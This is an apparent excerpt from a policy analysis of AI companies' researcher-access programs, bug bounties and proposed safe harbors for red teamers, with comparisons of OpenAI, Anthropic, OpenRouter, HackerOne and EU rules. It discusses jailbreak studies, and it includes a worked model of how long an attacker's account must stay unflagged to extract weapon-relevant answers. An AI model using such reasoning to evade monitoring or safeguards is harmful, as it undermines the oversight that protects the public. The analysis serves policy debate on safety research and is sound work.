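In June 2026, only organizations could apply through OpenAI's form for biologists, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. OpenAI asked them to confirm, among other things, that they had ways to report misconduct and a named person who oversaw the access. They had to tell OpenAI about any suspected misuse within 24 hours. The approved uses included biosecurity research, so a university team that tests a model's knowledge of virology might have qualified.

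OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a second, even narrower route, for select institutions that already have a service agreement and apply through their account representative. OpenAI lets its models give these institutions more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but still blocks content associated with weapons.

In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, an immunology doctoral student in the United States complains that they cannot apply for access as an individual. The student's department pays for a personal account because people in the lab use different AI tools for different jobs. The student has already given OpenAI an ID but reports being "limited for half of my work". They propose a yearly check of each applicant's background, transcripts or grants, and publications. A virologist in Taiwan has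 a similar problem because their university has no institutional account. OpenAI had blocked the virologist's question about whether acidity changes inside cells infected with an enterovirus.

These reports come from the users themselves and describe refusals rather than suspensions. OpenAI has a reason to prefer organizations, because an organization can supervise its members and take responsibility for them. The student's documents would prove that the applicant is a biologist, but as the Biopreparat example showed, that is weak evidence that the work is harmless. However, the rule also excludes people whose universities supervise them but don't buy AI services centrally. OpenAI could ask a supervisor or biosafety office to vouch for them without requiring the university to become a customer.

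Anthropic names a Life Sciences Verification Program in its usage policy and sometimes considers exemptions from its safeguards for projects it funds. When it invited applications for research on rare diseases, Anthropic wrote that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers "may be eligible for exemptions". Anthropic doesn't offer this possibility in its programs for safety researchers.

### Research credits without an exemption

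OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers up to $1,000 in API credit to people at universities, nonprofits and other research organizations. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, the company reviews applications once a quarter and usually delivers the credit four to six weeks later. Someone who applies just after the March review would therefore wait about 17 to 19 weeks for the credit.

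OpenAI's listed topics for this program include alignment, robustness and "red teaming" approaches to misuse. That list is hard to reconcile with its usage policy, which forbids "unsolicited safety testing". A grant holder could argue that OpenAI solicited the tests when it approved the proposal. But OpenAI tells participants that they must still follow the usage policy, and that anyone who believes their research led to a ban should use the ordinary appeals process.

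Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program gives free credit for AI safety and alignment research. In an earlier version, described in 2024 in *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes?*, Anthropic asked researchers to email their institution, role and a research plan of two or three sentences, and promised to contact them within a few business days. By 2025, according to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, it received thousands of applications a month and reviewed them on the first Monday of each month. Anthropic did not offer participants any unreleased models or exempt them from its usage policy.

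Anthropic explains the lack of an exemption most fully in its guide to AI for Science, a sister program for scientists. There, Anthropic answers a question from red teamers about how to keep their account from being flagged. It calls such research crucial but says it will enforce its policy as usual when an organization reaches "violation rate thresholds", because exemptions would make the program hard to sustain.

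Anthropic may use "rate" to mean the share of requests that break its rules, or it may mean violations per day. If it means the share, 300 forbidden prompts would give an account with 3,000 requests a rate of 10%, but an account with 30,000 a rate of only 1%. The rate would be highest if a lab kept its red teaming in a separate account. Anthropic advises research groups in the program to share one account, despite the risk that one member's tests pose to the others.

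### Permission to attack the model itself

OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, has a procedure for red teamers. As of March 2026, its *Red Teaming* forbade jailbreaking and similar tests without prior approval, because most of the companies whose models OpenRouter sells don't allow them. It warned that the model's provider could ban users for unapproved tests, as could OpenRouter itself across its whole platform, so using a reseller is not a safe way around a developer's rules.

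To get approval, a researcher emails OpenRouter a description of the work, the models and providers to be tested, the planned attacks and a timeline. A decision generally takes five business days. OpenRouter says approval lets it coordinate with the providers and prevent the account from being flagged. This is closer to what a red teamer needs than anything OpenAI or Anthropic offers in the programs above. But approval is at OpenRouter's discretion, and the company doesn't explain what happens if a provider objects or its classifiers flag the tests anyway.

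Bug bounties can also authorize attacks, but usually only specific ones. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, meaning a jailbreak that consistently worked across many topics. Anthropic was interested in jailbreaks that could help people misuse the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI's safety bug bounty excludes jailbreaks that produce only rude language or information that is easy to find, and OpenAI runs private campaigns on subjects such as biological risk. Probably no bounty would cover a study that measures how often 50 harmless translated questions get past a refusal.

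The table compares the main programs, leaving out bounties and Anthropic's highest security tier.

| Program | Who may apply | What the company checks | What approval gives | Protection from suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Identity, account security, intended work | Fewer refusals in defensive security on some models | None promised |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organizations | Security skills, intended work, risk | Fewer refusals on more models; specialized models | None promised |
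| OpenAI biology access | Organizations | Affiliation, purpose, internal controls | Use of mainline models for approved biology research | None; OpenAI can suspend access at its discretion |
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Affiliated researchers and nonprofits | Relevance, legitimacy | Up to $1,000 in credit | None; usage policy applies |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Identity, security work | Fewer blocks in defensive security | None promised |
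| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organizations | Security record, testers, internal controls | Fewer blocks in authorized attacks | None promised |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | AI safety and alignment researchers | Research plan, background (in 2024) | Free credit | None; usage policy applies |
| OpenRouter's red-teaming approval | Customers | Purpose, models, methods, timeline | Permission to red team | Intended to prevent flags |

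### Does any program cover misalignment experiments?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publicly offers a program that adjusts safeguards or protects accounts for experiments on deception and similar behavior. OpenAI's trusted access programs cover cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's usage policy gives its cybersecurity and life sciences programs as examples, and its *Claude Mythos access* mentions the same two fields. Anthropic may have other programs, since an organization has to log in to its Verification Portal to see everything available to it.

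Both companies fund alignment work, so a student who runs the toy auction could apply for research credit, but the credit wouldn't protect the account. Anthropic's security program wouldn't help much either, because it changes only the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's separate "reasoning_extraction" safeguard could still block a request for Claude to write out its reasoning before each bid.

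Some experiments don't fit neatly into one field. In *Congnitive Diversion Research in Adversarial Intelligence*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a researcher describes testing whether an AI agent wastes time on decoys planted in a computer network. The researcher asks whether Trusted Access would permit such tests in a laboratory they own. The test looks like security research because it uses a network, but it measures the model's behavior, which OpenAI's list of uses for Daybreak doesn't mention.

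Researchers can sometimes do misalignment work by joining a program that selects a limited number of people:

- In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for early access to its next models (OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*). Participants could use the access only for safety research. Under OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), the company could read their prompts and end their access.
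- Anthropic has funded and mentored more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from their fellowship. They study some of the safety questions that Anthropic considers most important.
- The AI company Thinking Machines offers successful applicants model access and support for up to six months. Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grants* lists relevance to important problems in model safety among the selection criteria, so a misalignment experiment could qualify. Applications had a fixed deadline.

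Companies may have started with cybersecurity and biology because their classifiers block the most professional work in those fields, and because applicants there can show certificates or institutional backing. Misalignment research has no comparable certification. Many misalignment experiments may also run without triggering a classifier, in which case the lack of an advance-permission program does little harm. It matters most to researchers whose prompts look like fraud or hacking, and to labs that won't start without permission.

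### Is vetting worth the cost?

OpenAI says in *Trusted Access for Cyber* that it vets security workers to reduce obstacles for defenders while still preventing data theft, malware and unauthorized testing. In biology, OpenAI wants to separate well-governed research organizations from people without a legitimate scientific need. Anthropic gave a similar reason for restricting Claude Mythos Preview. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing*, Anthropic considered robust safeguards against misuse an unsolved problem across the industry.

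Vetting supplies some of the facts that a classifier can't get from a prompt. It can also be quick. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude blocked a security practitioner's work in the morning and Anthropic approved the practitioner the same afternoon.

Vetting would help safety researchers more if approval also protected their accounts. Take the hypothetical company from earlier, whose monitor flags 90% of 1,000 attackers and 30% of 5,000 safety researchers. Suppose the company approves 4,000 of the researchers and, by mistake, 20 of the attackers, and stops flagging everyone it approved. It would then flag 300 researchers instead of 1,500, but miss 118 attackers instead of 100. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm the 18 extra attackers could do, especially if approval also gave them a less restricted model.

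The 1,000 researchers without approval could end up worse off. Vetting reduces researchers' share of the flagged accounts in these two groups from about 63% (1,500 of 2,400) to about 25% (300 of 1,182). A reviewer who knows this has reason to be more suspicious of an unapproved person who claims to be doing research, even though that person's work hasn't changed.

The researchers left out may mostly be those without strong institutions behind them. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues criticized researcher access programs for limited representation of the research community, inadequate funding and a lack of independence from corporate incentives. OpenAI tries to broaden representation by giving special attention to applicants with few resources, but only in its credit program. OpenAI says a purchase or contract doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak.

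Delay was another complaint. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a 2025 policy brief based on the same study, concluded that researchers had to wait for unresponsive access programs or risk losing their accounts. Security researchers face this choice less now that Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days. Safety researchers who need OpenAI's credit still face it, and a 17-week wait can be long enough for a newer model to replace the one they planned to study.

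Applicants may also never learn why a company turned them down. OpenAI's support staff can't reveal the checks behind a failed Daybreak verification or override the result. Anthropic lets people rejected from its security program reapply after seven days with stronger evidence, but it doesn't reply individually to unsuccessful applicants for AI for Science credit. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an attacker could use a detailed explanation to prepare a better application. A company could still say whether the problem was the applicant's identity, the institution or the proposed research.

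No approval rates for these programs appear to be public. The nearest figures come from Anthropic, which receives thousands of applications for research credit each month and extended Mythos Preview to 150 more organizations in June 2026. These are different programs, so the figures can't be combined into an approval rate. Without data on who applies and who is accepted, outsiders can't tell whether companies favor well-connected groups or whether those groups apply more often.

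The most serious objection is that the company decides who may test its own product. OpenAI's biology terms let it suspend access to protect the "safety, security and integrity of the Services or its business". There is no sign that OpenAI has used this clause against a critic, but the clause could cover a researcher whose findings embarrassed the company, because they could harm its business. A company can also shape the evidence without suspending anyone, by approving studies of problems it expects to fix and rejecting the rest. Published results would then make its models look safer than they are, and readers would have no record of the rejected proposals.

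## Would a safe harbor protect researchers without protecting attackers?

A company can promise not to sue good-faith researchers without helping attackers much, because the promise leaves its filters and bans in place. A promise not to suspend researchers' accounts carries more risk, since an attacker who passes as a researcher can keep trying to misuse the model. OpenAI has made part of the first promise, but no major AI company is known to have made the second in full.

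### The two promises

Longpre and colleagues proposed both promises in 2024, calling the first a legal safe harbor and the second a technical one. Both would cover research into any flaw in a company's AI system, including attempts to get answers that the company's usage policy forbids.

The legal safe harbor mainly concerns two US laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue people who access its computers without authorization. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) lets it sue people who get around technical locks on copyrighted works. Under the proposal, the company would treat good-faith research as authorized under the first law, give up Section 1201 claims against it, and waive any contract terms that forbid it. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

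In return, researchers would test only the systems the company lists, avoid disrupting them, and report flaws promptly. A researcher who came across other people's data would have to stop, report it and delete all copies.

The likelihood of a lawsuit is hard to judge. Longpre and colleagues point to legal action against security researchers and to OpenAI's allegation, in a copyright case, that the New York Times had hacked ChatGPT to gather evidence. They don't cite any case of an AI company suing a safety researcher.

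The promise also couldn't prevent a criminal prosecution, because a company can't waive criminal law. In some places, knowingly generating certain images is illegal even for a red teamer. Longpre and colleagues want governments to address this through legislation or a policy statement. In 2022, for example, the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research.

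### Why a promise not to sue doesn't restore an account

A company could keep its promise not to sue under the legal safe harbor and still ban a researcher for life, because its contract usually allows it to refuse service. None of the suspended researchers described earlier reported a lawsuit, so the legal safe harbor alone would not have helped them.

In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, eight members of the group argue that the threat of suspension deters honest researchers from studying weaknesses but doesn't stop attackers from exploiting them. The argument is plausible, because a criminal can accept losing an account more easily than a doctoral student who may need one to finish a thesis.

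Under the technical safe harbor, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research. It would also agree not to restrict a study for fear that the results might hurt its interests, and to restore accounts penalized by mistake. This is weaker than a guarantee, because a company whose classifier wrongly suspended a researcher could argue that it had kept its word if it later corrected the error.

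Neither promise would remove every reason for caution. In a talk about the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, the speaker says some researchers also worry about their chances of getting a job at the companies they test.

### Judging what a researcher did

Longpre and colleagues want to judge good faith by researchers' conduct rather than their status, an idea they take from an earlier proposal to protect research on social media. A student would qualify by reporting a jailbreak and keeping it confidential, and being a professor would not protect someone who sold it to criminals. The judgment has to come afterwards because nobody can know in advance whether a researcher will follow the rules.

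Longpre and colleagues also object to letting the company alone decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over that decision. A researcher whose findings embarrassed the company would then depend on that company's opinion. The group considers removing this clause the most important condition of a legal safe harbor. The researcher could then defend the work in court if there were a dispute.

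This approach suits lawsuits better than suspensions. A court can examine the whole project months later, including what the researcher reported and when. A classifier may flag the account on the second day of testing, before the researcher has found anything to report. The company can then look only at the plan, the prompts and the researcher's identity. The technical part of the proposal therefore relies heavily on institutions, even though the group wants protection to depend on people's conduct rather than their identity.

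### How would a company recognize a researcher?

Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let universities, nonprofits or government bodies vouch for researchers. Each partner would receive its own API keys, choose who could use them, and be responsible for any misuse. Meta already had a similar arrangement with the University of Michigan for research on its social media data. Companies choosing partners on their own might pick only a few or exclude their critics. The US National AI Research Resource, a public program that gives researchers computing power and access to models, could help choose them.

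A company unwilling to share control over access could instead let suspended researchers appeal under published criteria, ideally to an independent reviewer. It would also publish the outcomes, giving outsiders information that current appeals don't provide.

The group's most detailed plan combines a registration before the research with an appeal afterwards. Suppose a doctoral student wants to send a model 3,000 questions about pathogens. The student registers the API key, the university, the investigators, the forbidden topics and the dates. If a classifier flags the account, the company looks for a registration and may suspend the account if it finds none. If it finds one, it asks three questions:

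- Does the account belong to a recognized research institution?
- Do the flagged prompts fit the registered topics and dates?
- Is there any evidence that the researcher broke the disclosure rules, for example by publishing a flaw too early?

If the answers favor the student but the company is still worried, it can suspend the account and explain why to the student's supervisor. The student can then appeal, and the group suggests a time limit such as 30 days. The company could also ask the department whether it stands by the work.

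Registration would help a reviewer but would also exclude some of the people the proposal is meant to help. Reid Southen, the co-author whose Midjourney bans are the paper's main example, is a concept artist and might fail the first test.

### Could an attacker pass as a researcher?

Longpre and colleagues reply that both safe harbors protect only people who obey the law and the disclosure rules. Someone who used a model for fraud could not escape a lawsuit by claiming to be a researcher. They also expect that checks with institutions would exclude "the vast majority of malicious actors", but offer no data to support this.

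A safe harbor from lawsuits would give attackers little protection. An attacker who claimed it would have to show a court a record of tests and reports, and the company could still block the attacker's requests and close the account in the meantime.

The argument is less convincing for suspensions. An attacker could register a plausible project and keep to its topics and dates. The disclosure rules would catch someone who published a jailbreak too soon, but a person who wants a poison recipe for their own use has no reason to publish anything. Reporting one minor flaw might even help them look sincere.

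Requiring institutional backing makes deception harder, since an attacker would have to join an institution, fool one or steal a registered key. But it wouldn't prevent all deception, as Anthropic found when working scientists concealed where their biology requests came from.

If a university could lose access for all its researchers over misuse, it would have good reason to vouch only for familiar, mild experiments. The safe harbor would then protect the studies least likely to need it, and caution would shift from individual researchers to their universities.

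### Should the account stay open during a review?

If a company suspends an account before reviewing it, an innocent researcher loses access until the review is finished. A thirty-day delay would be almost three times as long as the eleven days that log4j, the security researcher who took apart a television's software, waited for OpenAI to restore an account. But leaving the account open during the review can give an attacker time to finish the attack.

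Take the earlier example of a group that needs 100 answers to build a weapon and has a 5% chance of being caught on each request. Now suppose that after the first flag, the account stays open for a review lasting *t* days while the group sends *r* requests a day. Only the requests before the review then have to escape detection, so the group's chance of finishing is:

0.95^(100 − *r* × *t*)

Once *r* × *t* reaches 100, the group always finishes. The table assumes that the model keeps answering during the review and that reviewers always recognize the attacker at the end.

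| Length of review with the account open | Chance of finishing at 10 requests a day | Chance of finishing at 50 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| No review; account closed at the first flag | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1 day | 1.0% | 7.7% |
| 3 days | 2.8% | 100% |
| 7 days | 21% | 100% |
| 30 days | 100% | 100% |

A company could therefore leave a slow account open for a day at little extra risk, but not for a month. It could also limit a flagged account to ten requests a day until the review ends. That would slow a fast attacker, but a researcher who had planned to send 300 prompts a day would make little progress. If a whole lab shares the account, blocking only the flagged topic might be a better compromise, because colleagues could keep writing code.

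The risk of wrongly trusting someone also depends on what they are testing. If they are testing whether an image model copies films, the mistake doesn't help anyone build a weapon. A company could leave accounts open for most research and suspend them before investigating only in a few fields, such as biological weapons. Longpre and colleagues accept stricter disclosure rules for the most dangerous exploits, but they don't propose different account protection for different subjects.

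### What about harmful answers the model has already given?

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a memo to the US Congress, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) deny that more safety testing brings more risk. They argue that foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway, and that keeping flaws secret has long failed to make systems secure.

This is a good reason to look for flaws, but it doesn't address the answers that a successful test produces. If a model gives a researcher working instructions for a poison, the instructions end up in the researcher's files, where a thief or careless colleague could find them. The 2024 paper is more cautious than the memo. Longpre and colleagues write that they believe the benefits outweigh the risk of misuse, but they acknowledge that others may disagree and call for more evidence.

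Blocking a harmful answer would solve this problem, but suspending the account afterward doesn't, because the company can't take the answer back. Under a technical safe harbor, a company can keep its filters on for a researcher while promising not to close the account when the researcher triggers them. That would suit red teamers who need the ordinary filters left on. However, suspension also limits how many times someone can try to get past the filters. Without that limit, the company would need to be fairly confident in either its filters or its choice of researchers.

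### Who takes the blame?

If a protected account contributed to an attack, the company's records might show that a classifier had flagged the account and that staff had left it open. A mistaken suspension rarely causes the company as much trouble, since few people outside the lab hear about it. A cautious legal department therefore has good reason to prefer suspension.

The group answers that companies would remain responsible for preventing misuse, and partner institutions would be responsible for their own keys. An agreement between a company and a university might settle who pays, but it wouldn't stop a victim from suing the company or a newspaper from blaming it.

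Klyman and colleagues acknowledge that many companies' legal teams are risk-averse. Several companies had indicated that they would not change their practices until the government forced them to. In their memo, the researchers therefore ask Congress to extend a proposed safe harbor for social media research to AI platforms. That safe harbor is part of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. Such a law would put competing companies under the same obligation, but it would also have to specify who is liable when a protected researcher turns out to be an attacker.

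### What have companies adopted?

In late January 2024, after seeing an early draft of the proposal but before it was public, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbor for security research to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues considered this the closest to a full legal safe harbor among the seven companies they compared, though its scope was still ambiguous. They emailed OpenAI to ask about research exemptions from its usage policy and received no reply.

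An open letter followed in March 2024, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed it. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes its requests for a legal safe harbor and for independent reviewers to assess researchers' applications for access. The signatories hoped independent review would prevent "counterproductive account suspensions", but the request for reviewers was mostly about who gets access.

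A year later, in February 2025, Stanford HAI found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, and it urged governments to require safe harbors if companies did not adopt them. OpenAI still covered academic safety research only in limited cases. Cohere allowed attacks on its API if testers reported the results, but it did not explicitly promise not to sue them. Anthropic had started paying for certain jailbreaks, but this rewards particular findings and does not protect research in general.

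OpenAI's usage policy currently bans "unsolicited safety testing," which makes the company's position harder to interpret. A doctoral student's jailbreak study could qualify as academic safety research under the safe harbor and also violate the usage policy. The two rules don't strictly contradict each other, since OpenAI could decide not to sue the student and still close the account.

In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programs for outsiders to report flaws to companies, introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action over it, and grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service. They also agree to support researchers who face claims from third parties. According to CyberScoop, the safe harbor is meant to cover AI safety as well as security.

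The framework addresses several of the 2024 complaints. It covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and HackerOne tells customers in its guide that they should not decide alone what counts as good faith and may not withdraw protection retroactively. HackerOne cites *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by some of the same researchers about how outsiders should report flaws in general-purpose AI. Researchers need clear reporting rules because they can't meet the conditions of a safe harbor without knowing what to report, to whom and when.

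HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default in new programs, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. HackerOne's announcement names Anthropic as a customer but doesn't say whether Anthropic has adopted the AI safe harbor. Neither the announcement nor the guide mentions suspensions. A researcher could argue that an exemption from the terms of service also rules out punishment under those terms, but the company could answer that it promised only not to sue.

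### The failed request for a US copyright exemption

Every three years, the US government can exempt certain activities from section 1201's ban on getting around technical locks. Security researchers already had an exemption. In 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one that would cover research into bias in generative AI. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academic researchers wanted it to cover research into other harmful outputs too. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research.

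The head of the Copyright Office recommended rejecting the request in October 2024. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) accepts that the research is valuable and probably doesn't infringe copyright, but concludes that the obstacle is companies' control over access to their own closed systems, not section 1201. In support, the office quoted Longpre and colleagues' own observation that legal safe harbors don't prevent suspensions.

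The office also doubted that ordinary red teaming breaks section 1201 at all:

- **New accounts.** A banned user who opens another account logs in with valid credentials and doesn't break the lock.
- **Rate limits.** A researcher who waits between requests is complying with the limit.
- **Jailbreaks.** The system processes a jailbreak like any other prompt, so the prompt doesn't disable a technical lock.

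Its evidence included Masterkey, a jailbreak study that is a clearer example of a suspension limiting safety research than most of the public complaints. Repeated failed jailbreaks on Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, led to an account suspension. The researchers left Ernie out of their main experiment and ran only a smaller one on it. The office accepted that account controls had hindered the study but saw no sign that fear of section 1201 had contributed.

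The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, supported the request. It argued that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions could count as breaking a technical lock. It also gave more weight than the Copyright Office did to researchers' reports that the law deterred them. The Office wanted concrete examples of abandoned studies, which are hard to find for the reasons given earlier.

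IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson, a Copyright Office official, saying that the denial was not a judgment on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201." The Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024) puts the resulting rules into effect for three years from October 28, 2024.

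The decision still helped researchers, who can now cite an official opinion that common jailbreaking methods probably don't violate section 1201. A court could disagree, and the opinion doesn't settle whether such research violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The office suggested that Congress might wish to act and invited researchers to bring better evidence to the next round. Even a successful request would not have required a company to reopen an account.

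### Does the EU code forbid suspensions?

The European Union comes closer to protecting accounts. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet those duties. The code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have them.

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the code agree to give enough independent outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. They don't have to provide this access for models that qualify as similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one. They also promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for their tests or publications.

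The evaluators have to meet five conditions. They may not:

- intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission;
- intentionally misuse sensitive or confidential user data;
- intentionally use their access for activities that seriously endanger public safety;
- use their findings to threaten anyone;
- ignore the company's published procedure for reporting flaws.

That procedure may not hold up publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. That limit is about six weeks, roughly half the 90 days that Longpre and colleagues describe as usual.

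Closing an evaluator's account to punish a critical paper would almost certainly count as technical retaliation. It is less clear whether an automatic suspension would. If a classifier closes the account after 150 flagged prompts, the evaluator's tests caused the suspension, but the company could deny retaliating. The code doesn't mention account suspensions by name or require companies to restore an account within a certain time.

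The promise also covers only evaluators the company has selected. The company must publish its selection criteria, which makes favoritism easier to spot, but the promise does not protect a student who tests a model from an ordinary account. Even for selected evaluators, the code does not ban all suspensions, and neither does HackerOne's framework or the Justice Department's policy on prosecutions.
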